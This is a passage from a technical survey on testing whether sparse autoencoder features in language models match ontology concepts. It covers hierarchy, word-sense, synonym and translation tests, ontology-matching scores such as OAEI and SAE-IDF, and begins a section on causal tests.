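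*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) offers a simpler explanation. It takes symmetric branches of WordNet's is-a hierarchy and shows that word2vec, an older method that learns a vector for each word from the words that appear near it, also arranges them hierarchically. The directions along which the vectors vary most separate the broad branches, and directions with less variation separate the finer ones. Language models show the same pattern, which doesn't require general and specific directions to be exactly at right angles. A geometric match with WordNet is therefore real, but it could come from patterns of word use, without the model inferring "dog" from "corgi".

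Researchers can also use geometry to guess is-a relations. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a direction for each of many attributes and treats one concept as a kind of another if it scores highly on the other's attributes. The inferred relations agree well with WordNet's. The same method can also be used to find a concept that covers two others. For "dog" and "wolf" it returns "predator", which is sensible, but the nearest concept above both in WordNet is "canine".

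Geometry and co-activation can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of features. The table shows three idealised cases, using $d$ for diabetes and $t$ for type 2 as before and assuming that the probe for type 2 finds the direction of $d + t$.

| Parent and child features | Implication | Cosine between the features | Score $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent along $d$, child along $t$ | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
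| Parent along $d$, child along $d + t$ (full absorption) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Unrelated parent that fires almost everywhere | near 1 | near 0 | near 0 |

In the first row, the SAE has separated the two parts perfectly, and the features look unrelated by direction alone. Absorption makes them look related because the child contains the parent's direction, but the two never fire together. A search for similar directions would therefore find the hierarchy most easily in the dictionary that fails the co-activation test. Peng and colleagues saw something like this in their features for two-letter beginnings such as "ab" and "ap". The median cosine similarity of these features fell from 0.144 in a dictionary of about 32,000 features to 0.008 in the largest dictionary, where the parent feature had recovered.

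The score $S$ doesn't distinguish the first two rows, and implication doesn't distinguish the first from the third, so both tests are needed to claim that two features have an is-a relation. Chicken and egg would still pass both tests if the two usually appear in the same texts. Only the ontology's own labels can rule out this error, for instance labels on passages about eggs that have nothing to do with chickens.

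## Testing whether features separate the senses of a word

Two concepts can be hard to tell apart because they share a name. For "cold", *Disambiguation of biomedical text using diverse sources of information* lists three UMLS concepts: common cold, cold sensation and, as an abbreviation, chronic obstructive airway disease. A feature that fires on the word regardless of its meaning can't match any of them well. The reverse problem is a feature that fires on only one of a concept's several names.

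### Polysemous words and polysemantic features

A polysemous word has several meanings, while a polysemantic feature responds to several unrelated things. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a feature that fires on mentions of both Socrates and Los Angeles. This feature is polysemantic, although neither name is ambiguous. A feature that fires on every use of "cold" simply responds to the spelling, and it looks polysemantic only when compared with an ontology. Features can also respond to spelling across different words. *SAGE* (2025) describes a feature in Qwen3-4B that fires on "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" but not on "Amsterdam" or "hamster".

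Suppose "cold" occurs 300 times in a collection of notes, and a feature fires on all 300 occurrences and nothing else. The three concepts that "cold" can refer to also appear under other names, and the feature misses those mentions.

| Concept | All mentions | Mentions as "cold" | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cold | 200 | 150 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Cold sensation | 200 | 120 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
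| Chronic obstructive airway disease | 300 | 30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The feature's precision for each concept is the share of uses of "cold" that have that meaning, so the three precisions add up to 1. With an F1 cut-off of 0.5, the feature would count as a match for the common cold. In notes from a clinic where 95% of uses refer to the illness, its precision would be 0.95, and a reader could not tell from the score that the feature doesn't separate the meanings. A sense test therefore needs similar numbers of examples for each meaning.

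### PS-Eval

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues built a test of this kind, called PS-Eval, in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025). It uses pairs of sentences from Word-in-Context (WiC), a dataset that records whether a word has the same meaning in both sentences. For example, "space" has different meanings in a sentence about astronauts and one about the gap between someone's teeth. The researchers kept only words that are a single token in GPT-2 small, which left 1,112 pairs, half with the same meaning and half with different ones.

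For each pair, they put the sentences into a fixed template and found the SAE feature with the highest activation on the target word. The strongest feature should be the same if the meaning is the same, and different otherwise:

| | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Same strongest feature | true positive | false positive |
| Different strongest features | false negative | true negative |

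Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs with the same strongest feature. Specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs with different strongest features. Neither is enough alone, because an SAE whose strongest feature was random would have a specificity of almost 1 and a recall of almost 0.

Most of the SAEs read the fourth layer of GPT-2 small. Accuracy rose from 0.60 with about 6,000 features to 0.67 with about 49,000, then levelled off; guessing would give 0.50. Minegishi and colleagues ranked ReLU SAEs first by F1, JumpReLU second and TopK third, and concluded that designs with a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity don't necessarily separate meanings better. The table shows some of their results. Its last row is for an imaginary SAE whose strongest feature is always the same. The ReLU precision is calculated from its F1 and recall.

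| SAE | Active features | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 531 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| JumpReLU | 729 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| TopK, *k* = 384 | 383 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| TopK, *k* = 96 | 96 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Always the same feature | – | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

JumpReLU's second place means little, since its results are almost identical to those in the last row. The TopK SAE with 384 active features was better at telling meanings apart than its rank suggests. Its precision and recall imply a specificity of about 0.73, compared with roughly 0.5 for the ReLU SAE. The ranking may not hold for the much sparser SAEs that researchers usually study, because all but one of the SAEs in the table had hundreds of active features, in a model whose activations have only 768 dimensions. These SAEs were trained on WiC itself, and SAEs trained on general web text had higher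 recall but lower precision.

Specificity rose from about the sixth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers onwards, which is plausible because a model needs several layers to combine a word with its context. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* found a similar trend: the share of features confined to a single category of token fell from 85.3% at the input layer to 4.4% at layer 6. But reconstruction also got worse with depth in GPT-2 small, and a noisier choice of strongest feature would raise specificity too. The same caution applies to SAEs trained on the attention mechanism's output, which had higher specificity but lower F1 than those trained on other parts of the same layer.

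### Is the strongest feature the right one to test?

Minegishi and colleagues also ran PS-Eval on public SAEs, including one for Gemma-2-2B, a much larger model than GPT-2 small.

| Model | Accuracy | Same strongest feature when meaning is the same | Same strongest feature when meanings differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.66 | 94% | 62% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 | 72% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.52 | 74% | 70% |

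In Gemma-2-2B, the strongest feature hardly depends on the word's meaning. Another feature that fires on the same word may distinguish its meanings, so this result doesn't show that the model can't tell them apart. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the features accounting for the most activation were systematically less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently firing features supplied 7.8% of the total activation on each input.

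One of PS-Eval's examples shows how the strongest feature can mislead. Minegishi and colleagues examined which next tokens the strongest feature promotes for each use of a word. For "space", these included "flight" and "gravity" in a sentence about an astronaut, and "occupied" and "vacated" in a sentence about teeth. But for "ball" in the sense of a dance, the top tokens were "oons", "istics" and "oon", which complete "balloons", "ballistics" and "balloon". The feature seems to respond to the word's spelling. They acknowledge that the strongest feature may have nothing to do with the word's meaning, and suggest comparing the whole pattern of active features instead.

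WiC also doesn't specify how different two uses must be to count as different meanings. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) tested chat models on new WiC-style pairs. Giving the models a list of possible senses raised their average accuracy from 67.7% to 71.9% on fine distinctions and from 74.9% to 81.0% on coarse ones. When people reviewed 140 of the models' apparent errors on fine distinctions, they judged the model to be right in 76. Some of an SAE's errors on PS-Eval may likewise be disagreements about where one sense ends and another begins. An ontology avoids much of this problem because it lists the senses it distinguishes.

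A different test on Gemma-2-2B and a DeepSeek-R1 model looked more favourable to SAEs, but it measured polysemantic features rather than word senses. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared how strongly each feature or neuron activates on different categories, such as parts of speech or news topics. If $f_i$ is the distribution of a feature's activations on category $i$ of $k$, and $M$ is the average of these distributions, its separability is

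$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

where $H$ is entropy in bits, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. $D$ is 0 if the feature activates in the same way on every category and 1 if the distributions never overlap. On 14 categories of encyclopedia entry, Gemma's neurons averaged 0.41, an SAE with about 16,000 features 0.62, and one with about 65,000 features 0.68.

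Part of that gain may come from the scoring rule, which gives a feature a score of 1 whenever it activates on only one category. Sparse features do this more easily. If the categories are parts of speech, a feature that activates on every use of the noun "cold" also scores 1. The same formula could test word senses if the categories were the senses of a single word, and the "cold" feature would then score close to 0.

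### Several names for one concept

A feature that fires on only one name of a concept misses the concept's other names, which lowers its recall. Suppose a collection mentions myocardial infarction 100 times: 70 times by its full name, 20 times as "MI" and 10 times as "heart attack". A feature that fires on every use of the full name and nothing else has a recall of 0.70 and an F1 of 0.82, which looks like a good match. But its recall is 1 for the full name and 0 for the other two, so its average over the three names is 0.33. Researchers should therefore report recall separately for each name.

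Some features do respond to synonyms. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained SAEs on vectors that each represent a whole medical question or passage. A feature for kidney stones had an activation of 0.50 on a question about kidney stones and 0.49 on a relevant passage that used "urolithiasis" instead. Its activation was only 0.34 on a less relevant passage that contained "kidney stones". However, the first passage also mentions "stone episodes", which weakens the evidence. Training also used relevance labels to make the representations of questions and their answers more similar, which ordinary SAE training doesn't do.

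Translations are a harder test because almost every word changes. Serbian allows a cleaner comparison, since people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters and a program can convert one to the other without changing a word. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared which features were active in Gemma 3 models at the end of each of 30 sentences. The same sentence in both scripts had an average overlap (Jaccard score) of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences. The overlap between scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

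Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, then used 300 sentences and the 27-billion-parameter model. Averaged over layers, the overlap was 0.73 when only the script changed, 0.63 when an English sentence was reworded, and 0.50 when Serbian was changed to Russian. The overlap between an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation was still 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences.

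Overlap between whole sets of features doesn't show whether any particular feature follows its concept. Karne therefore selected features that fired on both an English sentence and its reworded Russian translation and had automatic labels describing content, such as "diseases and conditions". The table shows how often these features failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original wording | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
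|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The selection favours English and Russian, so it probably exaggerates the gap between those languages and Serbian. The selection can't explain the gap between the two Serbian scripts, which Karne suggests may reflect how much text in each script the model was trained on. The later layer was also less consistent across languages, although later layers were better at separating meanings in GPT-2 small. So the best layer for telling senses apart may not be the best for recognising a concept in every language.

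A feature that fires in every language may be responding to punctuation rather than a concept. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that many of the features that several languages shared most consistently just before a model gave its answer fired on full stops and colons. A translation test should therefore also check that the feature does not fire on unrelated sentences in each language.

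### When a shared word creates a category

Wording can affect features even when the input contains no words. For example, Grandien and colleagues found a "pool" feature in CLIP's encodings of images, with narrower features below it for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. Ponds and swimming pools both contain water, but a billiards table looks nothing like either. CLIP learned from images paired with text, and the researchers attribute the grouping to the shared word "pool".

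They don't report a direct test of this explanation. One such test would be to look for the same grouping in DINOv2, which learned from images alone. If the grouping were absent there, the word would be the likely cause.

Compared with WordNet, the general feature would match several concepts whose only common ancestor is very broad. It would look polysemantic, but WordNet lists "pool" as a name for both the water and the game, which might explain the grouping. When a feature matches concepts that are far apart in the hierarchy, it helps to check whether they share a name. A shared name doesn't prove that wording caused the grouping, but it gives the researcher a specific explanation to test.

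### Building a sense test from an ontology

An ontology's lists of names supply most of what a sense test needs:

1. **Find the homonyms.** List every name in the ontology and keep those that belong to at least two concepts. "Nursing", for instance, can mean the profession or breastfeeding in the UMLS, according to *Biomedical word sense disambiguation with bidirectional long short-term memory*. Remove pairs in which one concept is an ancestor of the other, and have someone check that the remaining meanings are really different. *Simplifications are Absolutists* (2025) used coarse groups of WordNet senses for this purpose and obtained 164 homonyms.
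2. **Find the synonyms.** For each concept, choose at least two exact synonyms that have no word in common, such as "common cold" and "acute nasopharyngitis". Leave out synonyms that the ontology marks as broader or narrower.
3. **Collect sentences.** Find about 50 for each combination of name and meaning, from different documents, and have a person check the meaning. The clue to the meaning should come before the word, so that the model has already read it. *Exploiting MeSH indexing in MEDLINE to generate a data set* describes a way to get medical examples from the subject headings of journal abstracts. For general text, the CWSD-20 dataset that Zhou and colleagues used has 33,566 sentences covering 53 senses of 20 words.
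4. **Choose the feature.** On the selection set, find the feature with the best F1 for each concept, even if it isn't the strongest feature on the word. Use the reporting set for the remaining steps.
5. **Vary name and meaning separately.** The table shows what three kinds of feature would do if the target concept were the common cold.

| Text | Spelling feature | Feature for one name in one sense | Concept feature |
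|---|---|---|---|
| "cold", the illness | fires | fires | fires |
| "cold", the sensation | fires | silent | silent |
| "acute nasopharyngitis" | silent | silent | fires |
| "chilly" | silent | silent | silent |

6. **Compute two scores.** For a concept with a set of names $S$,

$$\text{name recall} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} P(\text{fires} \mid s \text{ names the concept}), \qquad \text{sense specificity} = 1 - P(\text{fires} \mid \text{shared name, other meaning})$$

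If a concept has three names, a feature that responds only to the spelling of one of them has name recall of 0.33 and sense specificity of 0. A feature that never fires has perfect sense specificity, so the two scores should be read together.

7. **Add a probe and translations.** Train a probe on the selection set to see whether the model's activations separate the meanings at all. Then translate the sentences and report name recall for each language separately.

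Results should be averaged separately for words with unrelated meanings and words with closely related ones, because a feature that fires on both senses suggests different things in each case. A feature that fires on "trach" for both the operation and the tube may represent a broader idea that covers both, whereas one that fires on "mg" for both magnesium and milligram is almost certainly responding to the letters.

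## Recording the correspondences and scoring the whole mapping

The tests described so far score one feature against one concept, or a few of each. To report on a whole dictionary, a researcher can treat its matched features as a second ontology and use methods from ontology matching, which finds and evaluates correspondences between the concepts of two ontologies. Only some of these methods work for features, because features come without names, definitions or stated relations.

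### What to record for each match

A correspondence consists of a feature, a concept, the relation between them and a confidence. A mapping, also called an alignment, is a set of correspondences. The usual relations come from SKOS, a web standard for vocabularies. *exactMatch* means that two entries are interchangeable in a wide range of uses, and *closeMatch* means that they are in some. *broadMatch* links an entry to a broader one, and *narrowMatch* to a narrower one. The direction is easy to get wrong. The statement "A broadMatch diabetes" means that diabetes is broader than A.

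The table records some features from the diabetes example. It calls a match exact if precision and recall are both at least 0.9.

| Feature | Relation | Concept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | exactMatch | type 2 diabetes | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| A | broadMatch | diabetes mellitus | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| C | broadMatch | diabetes mellitus | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| D | exactMatch | diabetes mellitus | 0.91 | 0.91 |
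| D | narrowMatch | type 2 diabetes | 0.55 | 0.92 |

SKOS makes exactMatch transitive, which can cause errors. Suppose another file links SNOMED CT's type 2 diabetes to ICD-10's E11 by exactMatch. Software may then infer that A exactly matches E11, although A never fires on unspecified diabetes, which the American version of E11 covers. closeMatch isn't transitive, so it is safer for features tested against only one ontology.

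F1 is a poor measure of confidence. C has an F1 of only 0.29 for diabetes, but it is almost certainly narrower than diabetes. One could instead resample the documents many times and record how often the pair gets the same relation.

SSSOM, the Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings, is a table format with one row per correspondence. Each row records the two identifiers, their relation, how the match was made and, optionally, a confidence and the versions of both sources. Versions matter for features because a number such as "feature 2,446" identifies a feature only within a particular model, layer and SAE. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) reports that the evaluation software used in the yearly ontology alignment competition has accepted SSSOM files since 2023.

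### One-to-one or many-to-many

Many matching systems let each entry appear in only one correspondence, which removes a lot of false candidates. *Open Ontologies* (Rovai, 2026) matched an ontology of mouse anatomy to one of human anatomy. The system initially proposed 12,557 correspondences, compared with 1,516 in the reference, and had a precision of 0.10. Precision rose sharply after three changes, one of which was stable matching. Stable matching pairs entries one to one so that no two entries would both score higher with each other than with their assigned partners.

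Stable matching can pair a concept with a feature that fits it poorly. In the dictionary with features A, B and C, it assigns A to type 2 diabetes (F1 0.92) and B to type 1 (0.90). That leaves C for diabetes in general, with an F1 of 0.29, even though A scores 0.69 for that concept. If the file doesn't record relations, C will look like the dictionary's diabetes feature. A minimum score would remove the pair, but then diabetes would have no match.

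Even expert ontologies don't always correspond one to one. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) introduces a benchmark of about 15,000 pairs from MeSH and SNOMED CT, in which some matches are many-to-many because SNOMED CT is finer-grained. A concept can also split across several learned features. It is therefore better to publish all the correspondences with their relations, and to use a one-to-one assignment only for counting, so that three near-duplicate features don't count as three successes.

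### Scoring a mapping against a reference

If experts have agreed on a reference mapping $R$, the precision of a proposed mapping $M$ is the share of its correspondences that are in $R$, and its recall is the share of $R$ that it contains. Both measures treat a near miss as a complete error. Suppose the reference records feature A as an exact match for type 2 diabetes, B as an exact match for type 1 diabetes, and C as narrower than diabetes. Two proposed mappings get A and B right, but one records C as an exact match for diabetes and the other records it as an exact match for wrist fracture. Both have a precision and recall of 0.67, although the diabetes error is much smaller.

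Ehrig and Euzenat (2005) addressed this problem in *Relaxed precision and recall for ontology matching* by replacing the count of shared correspondences with a measure of how close the two mappings are. If the right concept with the wrong relation gets half a point, the mapping with the diabetes error scores 2.5 out of 3, or 0.83, and the one with the fracture error stays at 0.67. The score depends on how much credit each kind of near miss gets, so researchers have to set those amounts before looking at the results.

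Another approach is to compare what the mappings imply. Euzenat (2007), in *Semantic precision and recall for ontology alignment evaluation*, points out that a fully correct mapping can have low precision under the ordinary definition. For instance, if the reference says only that A is exact for type 2 diabetes, a mapping that says only that A is narrower than diabetes scores zero. But the statement is true, and it follows from the reference because type 2 is a kind of diabetes. The semantic versions are

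$$P_{\text{sem}} = \frac{|\{m \in M : R \models m\}|}{|M|}, \qquad R_{\text{sem}} = \frac{|\{r \in R : M \models r\}|}{|R|}$$

where $\models$ means "implies, given both ontologies". In this example, semantic precision is 1. Semantic recall is 0, because knowing that A is narrower than diabetes doesn't reveal which type it matches.

Adding correspondences that follow from a correct one can inflate these scores. A mapping with one right and one wrong correspondence has a semantic precision of 0.5. Adding correspondences to eight ancestors of the right concept raises it to 0.9 without adding any information. Euzenat's research group acknowledges on its page *Ontology matching* that the measures "can still be cheated". *On fixing semantic alignment evaluation measures* (David and Euzenat, 2008) proposed combining the semantic and relaxed approaches, or limiting which correspondences count. A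 simple precaution is to score only the closest concept for each feature.

The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI), which has compared matching systems since 2004, recently added a track for relations other than equivalence. OAEI's *Overview & Interpretation* describes its "isAmong" score, which turns each correspondence into a set of descendants in the other ontology and measures how much the predicted set overlaps with the reference set. If a system links an entry to a concept with ten subtypes, but the reference links it to one of those subtypes, precision is about 0.1 and recall is 1. Matching features to concepts by their activations works similarly, but compares sets of text spans instead of subtypes.

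On this track, no system averaged an F1 above 0.20 over ten datasets, by either the ordinary score or isAmong. Most systems did little to find relations other than equivalence. On product classifications, where overlaps and broader or narrower matches are far more common than exact ones, the best isAmong F1 was 0.13. Mappings from features are likely to contain many inexact matches too, so software built to find exact matches is a poor choice for them.

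### Repairing contradictions

Correspondences that look reasonable separately can contradict each other. OAEI (2025) calls a mapping coherent if merging the two ontologies through the mapping leaves no concept unsatisfiable, meaning that nothing could fall under that concept. For example, if an ontology states that no disease is an organ, a mapping that places "kidney" under both makes "kidney" unsatisfiable. Repairing a mapping means removing or weakening correspondences until such contradictions disappear.

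LogMap, a logic-based matching system, repairs logical conflicts while it builds a mapping. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues report that only four of the 11 systems in the 2025 anatomy track produced coherent mappings, and all four were versions of LogMap. On ontologies about organising conferences, LogMap's mappings violated no consistency rules and had an F1 of 0.64. ALIN, the highest-scoring system, had an F1 of 0.65 but 107 violations, so repair seems to reduce accuracy only slightly.

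Features have no axioms for a mapping to contradict, but the hierarchy test can catch some of the errors that a contradiction would reveal. If a mapping records feature A as an exact match for type 2 diabetes and feature C as an exact match for diabetes, the pair fails the test because A and C never fire together. At least one of the correspondences must be wrong, and C's low recall shows that C is not an exact match for diabetes.

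Disjointness is harder to use. Even if an ontology states that nothing is both type 1 and type 2 diabetes, a sentence can mention both, so two features that fire on the same span don't contradict the ontology.

### How well current systems match biomedical ontologies

The anatomy track compares systems on the two ontologies that Rovai used. The table gives some of the 2025 results. Recall+ is recall on correspondences whose two names differ, so a system that only compares names scores zero.

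| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matcha | 0.951 | 0.931 | 0.941 | 0.820 |
| Agent-OM (language-model agents) | 0.959 | 0.883 | 0.920 | 0.698 |
| LogMapLLM (LogMap with a language model) | 0.964 | 0.842 | 0.899 | 0.588 |
| LogMap-Bio | 0.885 | 0.911 | 0.898 | 0.766 |
| Identical names only | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.766 | 0 |

The Bio-ML track is harder. Its disease tasks use the US National Cancer Institute's thesaurus (NCIT), the Human Disease Ontology (DOID), and two collections of genetic and rare diseases (OMIM and ORDO). Another task matches SNOMED CT to FMA, an ontology of anatomy. These are F1 scores without training mappings:

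| Task | LogMap | LogMap-Bio | LogMapLLM | Agent-OM | BERTMap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCIT and DOID | 0.867 | 0.908 | 0.907 | 0.753 | 0.883 |
| OMIM and ORDO | 0.589 | 0.715 | 0.626 | 0.375 | 0.646 |
| SNOMED CT and FMA, body parts | 0.651 | 0.680 | 0.682 | – | 0.790 |
| SNOMED CT and NCIT, drugs | 0.745 | 0.737 | 0.760 | 0.446 | 0.730 |
| SNOMED CT and NCIT, tumours | 0.736 | 0.771 | 0.782 | 0.211 | 0.643 |

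Language models helped most when they judged only the correspondences that a matching system was unsure about. In *LogMap Family welcomes LogMapLLM in the OAEI 2025*, Jiménez-Ruiz, Lushnei and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 this way with LogMap. *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (2025) describes the approach in more detail. On NCIT and DOID, it raised precision from 0.843 to 0.932 and lowered recall slightly, from 0.893 to 0.883. But LogMap-Bio, which used other ontologies from BioPortal as go-betweens and no language model, ranked first on average. Google has since replaced Gemini 2.5, so newer models may do better. OAEI (2026) scheduled the anatomy, Bio-ML and non-equivalence tracks again for 2026.

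### Building a reference for features

These scores all depend on a reference mapping that experts have agreed on, and no such reference exists for an SAE's features. One made for a particular SAE would stop applying when someone retrained it. But a small sample can be enough to estimate precision. For each sampled feature, experts read text where it fires and text where it doesn't, then judge whether the recorded relation is correct. To estimate recall, they have to start from a sample of concepts and check each concept's highest-scoring features, including those below the threshold.

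The reference can also record disagreement among experts. One version of OAEI's conference reference records the share of people who accepted each correspondence. The organisers then score systems either by counting every correspondence with a share above one half as correct or by using the shares directly. This would work well for features too, since people may well disagree about whether a feature matches a concept exactly or is slightly narrower.

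Reviewers also have to be accurate. OAEI simulates reviewers who answer a system's questions with different error rates. On the anatomy ontologies, LogMap's F1 was 0.880 without a reviewer, 0.912 with a perfect one, and 0.881 with one who was wrong 20% of the time. Even at an error rate of 10%, only about 75% of the reviewer's "yes" answers were correct, because most of the correspondences LogMap asked about were wrong. A language model used to check doubtful feature matches would have the same weakness.

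### Matching by activations or by description

Labelled text is scarce, but features can be matched by their descriptions without it. A language model reads the text that most strongly activates a feature and writes a short description, which ordinary concept normalization then links to the ontology. *GenOM* (2025) similarly matches two expert ontologies using generated descriptions of their concepts. Matching features by description can also reach concepts that no annotator has covered.

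It can also give the wrong relation. A's description would probably be "type 2 diabetes", and both methods record an exact match. But C and D would probably both be described as "diabetes", so both would become exact matches for diabetes mellitus. Their activations show that D is exact and C is narrower. The text that activates C is about diabetes, but it doesn't include the type 1 and type 2 cases that don't activate C.

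The usual test of a description, whether a language model can use it to pick out the text that activates the feature, wouldn't reveal this. On an equal mix of C's 40 spans and 40 random others, the description "diabetes" would classify about 93% of spans correctly, but as a predictor of C's activations on all 10,000 spans, it would have a precision of only 0.18. Another reason not to rely on the usual test is that SAEs with frozen parts also do well on it. A better test would include mentions of diabetes that don't activate C.

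Some descriptions are plainly wrong. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) found a Gemma-2-9B feature described as "mathematical or programming notation" that is active on 99% of the tokens in a large collection of varied text. They warn that generated names can mislead readers about why two things matched.

*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used 16,384 features from a protein model, with descriptions written by GPT-5. A classifier used the features to predict which of 161 classes an enzyme belonged to, with 79% accuracy, but this doesn't test the descriptions, because the classifier didn't use them. The paper also identifies the feature that carried the most information about membership in each of the broadest classes. For hydrolases,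 enzymes that split molecules using water, that feature's description mentions the arrangement of active parts found in one family of hydrolases. The description fits the class well, but the feature removes at most about 5% of the uncertainty about whether an enzyme is a hydrolase, perhaps because it covers only that family.

Descriptions are therefore useful for proposing candidates, especially for concepts without labels. The relation should come from activations, and a mapping should mark any row that is based only on a description.

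### SAE-IDF

Features can also help to match two expert ontologies. Yang and colleagues' method, SAE-IDF, compares concepts by all the features they activate:

1. Give the language model each concept's definition, parents and part-of relations, followed by its name.
2. Compute the SAE's feature activations on the tokens of the name, and average them over tokens and contexts.
3. Multiply each feature's average by a weight that is higher for rarer features.
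4. Rank the candidates in the other ontology by the cosine similarity of the weighted vectors.

The weight is inverse document frequency (IDF), which search engines have long used to give rare words more influence:

$$\text{idf}_f = \max\!\left(0,\ \log \frac{N}{1 + n_f}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of concepts in both ontologies and $n_f$ is the number on which feature $f$ fires. With 10,000 concepts, a feature that fires on all of them gets a weight of 0, one that fires on half gets about 0.7, and one that fires on nine gets 6.9.

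Yang and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2-9B with a dictionary of 131,072 features. For each of 634 NCIT concepts, the method had to find the right DOID concept among 100 candidates. The score is mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the right candidate's rank, so always ranking it second would score 0.5. The anatomy task had 3,298 candidates for each concept.

| Method | NCIT to DOID | Mouse to human anatomy |
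|---|---|---|
| SAE-IDF | 0.817 | 0.886 |
| The model's ordinary activations | 0.701 | 0.812 |
| SAE features without weighting | 0.696 | 0.801 |
| Random dictionary with weighting | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| Comparison of the text itself | 0.779 | 0.734 |

Learned features and weighting each contributed little without the other. On a test with Russian and English terms, leaving out the weights lowered MRR from 0.765 to 0.252. Yang and colleagues traced the drop to features that fire on almost everything. In the ten other tasks they examined, the "notation" feature was among the five largest contributors in 99% of the correct matches without the weights and in none with them. Anyone comparing concepts by their whole feature vectors should therefore weight the features first.

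SAE-IDF's gain over comparing the text was only 0.038 on the disease task, and it disappeared with Llama-3.1-8B. Text comparison is hard to beat on the biomedical tasks because about half the correct pairs have identical names. Yang and colleagues didn't test SAE-IDF against dedicated matching systems. One such system, BERTMap, had an MRR of 0.959 on the same two disease ontologies in the 2025 OAEI results, though the queries were different. Every query in the SAE-IDF test had a correct answer among the candidates, so the test didn't measure whether the method can detect that a concept has no counterpart. Yang and colleagues left out ICD codes because the codes came with no context.

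### Averaging over languages

In *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025) tried to remove the effect of wording by turning concepts from OAEI's conference ontologies into short English texts and translating these into French and Chinese. For each concept, they kept only the Gemma 2 features that fired on both the English text and its translation, and averaged the two activations. They then measured how well the similarity between two concepts' features correlated with whether the reference linked them, averaged over the model's layers.

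| Text | English only | English and French | English and Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Verbose | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Combining languages helped in every case, but by only 0.02 for the verbose texts with French. Even a correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation, and the reference had just 174 correspondences. Keeping only shared features also greatly shortens the list, from about a dozen to three for the concept "author" in one example, and this filtering might help even without a second language. The study lacks an important control for this, which would be to compare each English text with a reworded English version.

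The three features that remained for "author" had nothing obvious to do with authors. Their automatic descriptions mention the token "Sant", numerical outputs and the token "N". The descriptions may be wrong, but the features could also help identify authorship in combination even if none of them represents it individually.

When SAE-IDF matched "trainstation" in one knowledge graph to "RailwayStation" in another, two features, one for railroads and one for stations, accounted for 93% of the similarity. Neither feature alone would exactly match a railway station, since the first covers tracks and trains and the second presumably covers other kinds of station, but together they identify the concept.

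A mapping with one feature per row therefore can't show everything a dictionary holds about an ontology. For concepts without a good single match, a researcher could also report how well the whole weighted vector distinguishes the concept from similar ones. A high score would show that the features carry the information jointly. It wouldn't count towards coverage, because the model's ordinary activations can also identify many concepts, which isn't considered a match.

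## Testing whether the model uses a matched feature

A matching score shows only that a feature and a concept occur together in some collection of text. A feature for metformin can therefore score well as a match for type 2 diabetes. Klotz and colleagues found a similar case with images. In one SAE, the best match for the label "sports ball" was a feature that seems to respond to tennis. The four images that activated it most strongly were all tennis scenes, but one showed no ball and didn't have the label.

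A feature that follows the right concept may still have no effect on what the model writes. To find out, a researcher has to change something and check whether the output changes. There are three ways to do this.

| Test | What a positive result shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Change the concept in the input and watch the feature | the feature follows the concept, not something that usually accompanies it | that the output depends on the feature |
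| Remove the feature and watch the output | the output depended on the feature for these inputs | that the feature represents the concept, since removing something that accompanies it could have the same effect |
| Add the feature and watch the output | later layers respond to the feature's direction | that the model relies on this direction when nobody adds it |

### Changing one attribute of an image

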